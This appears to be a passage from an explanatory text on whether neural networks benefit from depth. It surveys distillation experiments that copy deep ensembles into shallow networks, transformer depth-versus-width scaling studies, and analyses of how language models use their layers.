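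With equal numbers of units, the two-layer networks had more weights and biases, for example 627 instead of 401 for eight inputs and 40 units. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the improvement. The extra parameters don't seem to explain it on their Kinematics dataset, where the best networks averaged 35 units with two layers (about 500 parameters) and 54 with one (about 540). The two-layer networks still had a 3.3 percent lower error.

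A bigger problem is that they chose each winner from almost 2,000 networks by finding the lowest error on the test data itself. They repeated the procedure ten times, but always with the same test data, which for the smallest dataset was about nine points. Small differences between the winners may therefore be due to luck.

### Copying a deep network

A shallow network can do worse than a deep one either because it can't represent a good enough function or because training doesn't find one. To separate these explanations, Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained deep networks on labelled examples, then trained a shallow network to reproduce the deep networks' outputs instead of the labels. If a shallow network of similar size can do this, the function doesn't need depth.

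Ba and Caruana's main test was TIMIT, a speech dataset on which the networks identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The model to copy was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks, whose outputs they averaged.

| Network | Parameters | Learned from | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
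| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | Ensemble | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | Ensemble | 20.0% |
| One convolutional network | 13 million | Labels | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine | 125 million | Labels | 18.5% |

The network with 8,000 units was trained on the same recordings both times, so it could represent a better function than the one it had learned from the labels.

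Copying is easier because the ensemble's outputs contain more information than the labels. A label names one of 183 classes, while the ensemble scores every class. Suppose the scores for three classes are 10, 20 and 30. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995, so the first two classes would have little effect on a network trained on the probabilities. The scores, however, show that the second class is much more plausible than the first. The ensemble can also reduce the effect of wrong labels, and it can score any number of new, unlabelled inputs. Ba and Caruana found that shallow networks trained on labels start to overfit before they become as accurate as deep ones, and that copying reduces this problem.

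The comparison with the three-layer network is not quite fair, because that network learned only from labels. A three-layer network might have copied the ensemble even better.

On images, shallower networks trained to copy deep ones remain less accurate. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their ensemble of 16 deep convolutional networks classified 93.8 percent of the test images correctly. Convolutional networks apply the same small group of weights at every position in a picture. The researchers trained shallower networks of several sizes to copy the ensemble, using an automatic search to find the best training settings and layer widths. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

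| Layers in the copy | 1 million parameters | 31.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

Without convolution, a second hidden layer adds 4.1 percentage points for the larger networks but almost nothing for the smaller ones, and five layers do worse than two at the larger size. With convolution, four layers and a million parameters beat one layer and 31.6 million. (Each convolutional copy also has an ordinary hidden layer, so even the shallowest of them has two hidden layers in all.)

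The convolutional results are strong evidence that depth is useful for images, but they don't prove that shallow networks can't represent the function. Copying the ensemble successfully proves that good weights exist, but a network can fail just because training didn't find them. At 10 million parameters, the gap between one and four convolutional layers is 7.2 points when the networks learn from labels and 5.3 when they copy the ensemble, so better training targets alone remove about a quarter of the gap. Extra convolutional layers also let each unit respond to a larger patch of the picture, which extra hidden layers in an ordinary network don't do.

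### The best shape for a transformer

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention combines information from different positions in the text, and a small network with one hidden layer then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Depth here means the number of transformer layers. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width, so a model with four times as many layers must be about half as wide to stay the same size.

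In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, each on 350 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They measured the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Deeper models had lower loss for the same number of arithmetic operations. Among models with about a billion parameters, accuracy on standard question sets rose as the number of layers increased from 8 to 18 to 36.

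Wider models did better for the same number of GPU hours, since more of their work can run in parallel. McLeish and colleagues say that this result probably reflects how they divided the work among processors, and that dividing it differently could change the result.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. A model with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion, so the deeper model gave the correct token a probability about 11 percent lower, on a geometric average. Its smaller size can't explain this, because 7 percent fewer parameters would add less than 0.01 to the loss according to the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for the loss of language models.

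*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 shapes of small transformers at twelve fixed sizes. The best depth rose from 6 layers at 300,000 parameters to 40 layers at 50 million.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, instead fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models. The formula splits the loss into separate terms for width m, depth ℓ and the amount of data, plus a constant:

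loss = A/m^a + B/ℓ^b + C/D^c + L₀.

The fit gave a = 0.98 ± 0.08 and b = 1.2 ± 0.3. If both exponents are exactly 1, the best width is proportional to the depth.

The next table shows how a tenfold increase in parameters would be split between depth and width according to these fits, assuming that the number of parameters is proportional to the depth times the square of the width.

| Fit | Range of models | Depth grows by | Width grows by |
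|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | 17 million to 7 billion parameters | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Liu and colleagues, with both exponents 1 | Chinchilla models | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Sun and colleagues | 300,000 to 50 million parameters | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

The range of sizes may explain some of the disagreement, but training settings probably matter too. *Don't be lazy* (2025) shows that under the usual ways of scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates, the best settings change with the number of layers. Settings that suit a 32-layer model can therefore make a 64-layer one look worse than it is. The paper's method, CompleteP, divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers, which kept the best settings nearly the same from 2 to 128 layers. It was the only method tested that consistently lowered the loss of deeper models without new tuning. McLeish and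 colleagues used a different scheme meant to let settings carry over between network shapes, and Sun and colleagues didn't tune separately for each depth.

Models with the same number of parameters can also need different amounts of computation. The computation attention uses to compare positions in the text is proportional to the depth times the width. The billion-parameter model with 36 layers has a width of 1,280, and the one with 8 layers has a width of 2,560, so this step takes 2.25 times as much computation in the deeper model. McLeish and colleagues wrote their own formula for counting operations because the usual rule of thumb leaves out such differences.

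A smaller experiment shows how the choice of comparison can favour depth. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), deepening a model from 12 to 18 layers lowered the loss more per added parameter than widening it from 768 to 1,152. But widening multiplied the total number of parameters in the layers by 2.25, and deepening by only 1.5. Each further parameter usually helps less, so the smaller increase has an advantage. The paper warns against concluding that depth is generally better.

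### What language models do with their layers

Removing one of the sawtooth network's 20 layers halves the number of teeth and makes the output wrong almost everywhere. Trained language models are much less sensitive to losing layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites an experiment in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers. This had little effect on its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test but hurt its performance in mathematics.

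Csordás and colleagues therefore concentrated on mathematics. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. They changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but much less when it was in the second. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, although it still affected the prediction of the current token. The second half seems mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token rather than compute intermediate results for later use.

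They also tested whether networks use more layers on harder problems. For each problem, they averaged the layers' positions, weighting each layer by how much it affected later computation. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in a chain of factual questions, though they used only 20 examples per level.

Csordás and colleagues also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They fitted linear maps that predict the larger model's state after each layer from the state of the smaller one. Layers matched best at the same relative position, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, we would expect some of them to have no good match. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same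 under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length.

Part of the decline in later layers comes from how transformers normalise their inputs. At the start of training, every layer adds a contribution of about the same size to a growing total, so later layers change the total by a smaller fraction. If the contributions were unrelated, this fraction would shrink gradually, in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's position. But in Llama the contributions drop sharply near the middle of the network, so normalisation is probably not the whole explanation.

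Transformers can learn to make more use of their deeper layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger in a model that reuses the same weights in many layers, and when models were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions, whose wording is hard to predict. On one set of harder multiplication and division problems, training only on the answers raised accuracy from 36 to 63 percent for the model with shared weights, and from 41 to 48 percent for the ordinary transformer.

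Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation for the exponent near 1 in their formula. Suppose each of ℓ layers separately approximates the same transformation, and the model averages the results. If the errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks like 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error, so the excess loss shrinks like 1/ℓ. Barron's bound of 1/n for n units in one hidden layer comes from the same averaging, so under this explanation adding layers works much like adding width.

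To test the idea, the researchers trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to copy random networks with 128 layers. When each layer of the copied network had its own independent weights, the excess loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers in the trained network. When all the layers of the copied network shared the same weights, they traced out a smooth path, which the trained networks could follow in larger steps. After enough training, the excess loss in this case fell about as fast as 1/ℓ³.

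Real language models looked more like the first case. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, 99.6 percent of tokens received similar small updates from most of the middle layers. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average update size was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, and successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues can't rule out other mechanisms for this pattern, and they leave open why the layers behave alike. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) looks for the reason in the nonlinearity of attention.

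Even with averaging, not all layers do the same job. The first and last layers of the Pythia models make large changes however deep the model is. Liu and colleagues also traced how a larger Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". An earlier group of layers retrieves information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts the city. So composition may take place between a few groups of layers, with added layers mainly making each group larger.

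If the middle layers do similar work, they may not need to be as wide as the others. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) narrowed the middle layers and widened the early and late ones. At sizes from 200 million to 2 billion parameters, these models had a lower loss than uniform-width models with the same number of parameters. According to the fitted curves, the variable-width models need 22 percent fewer arithmetic operations to reach the same loss.
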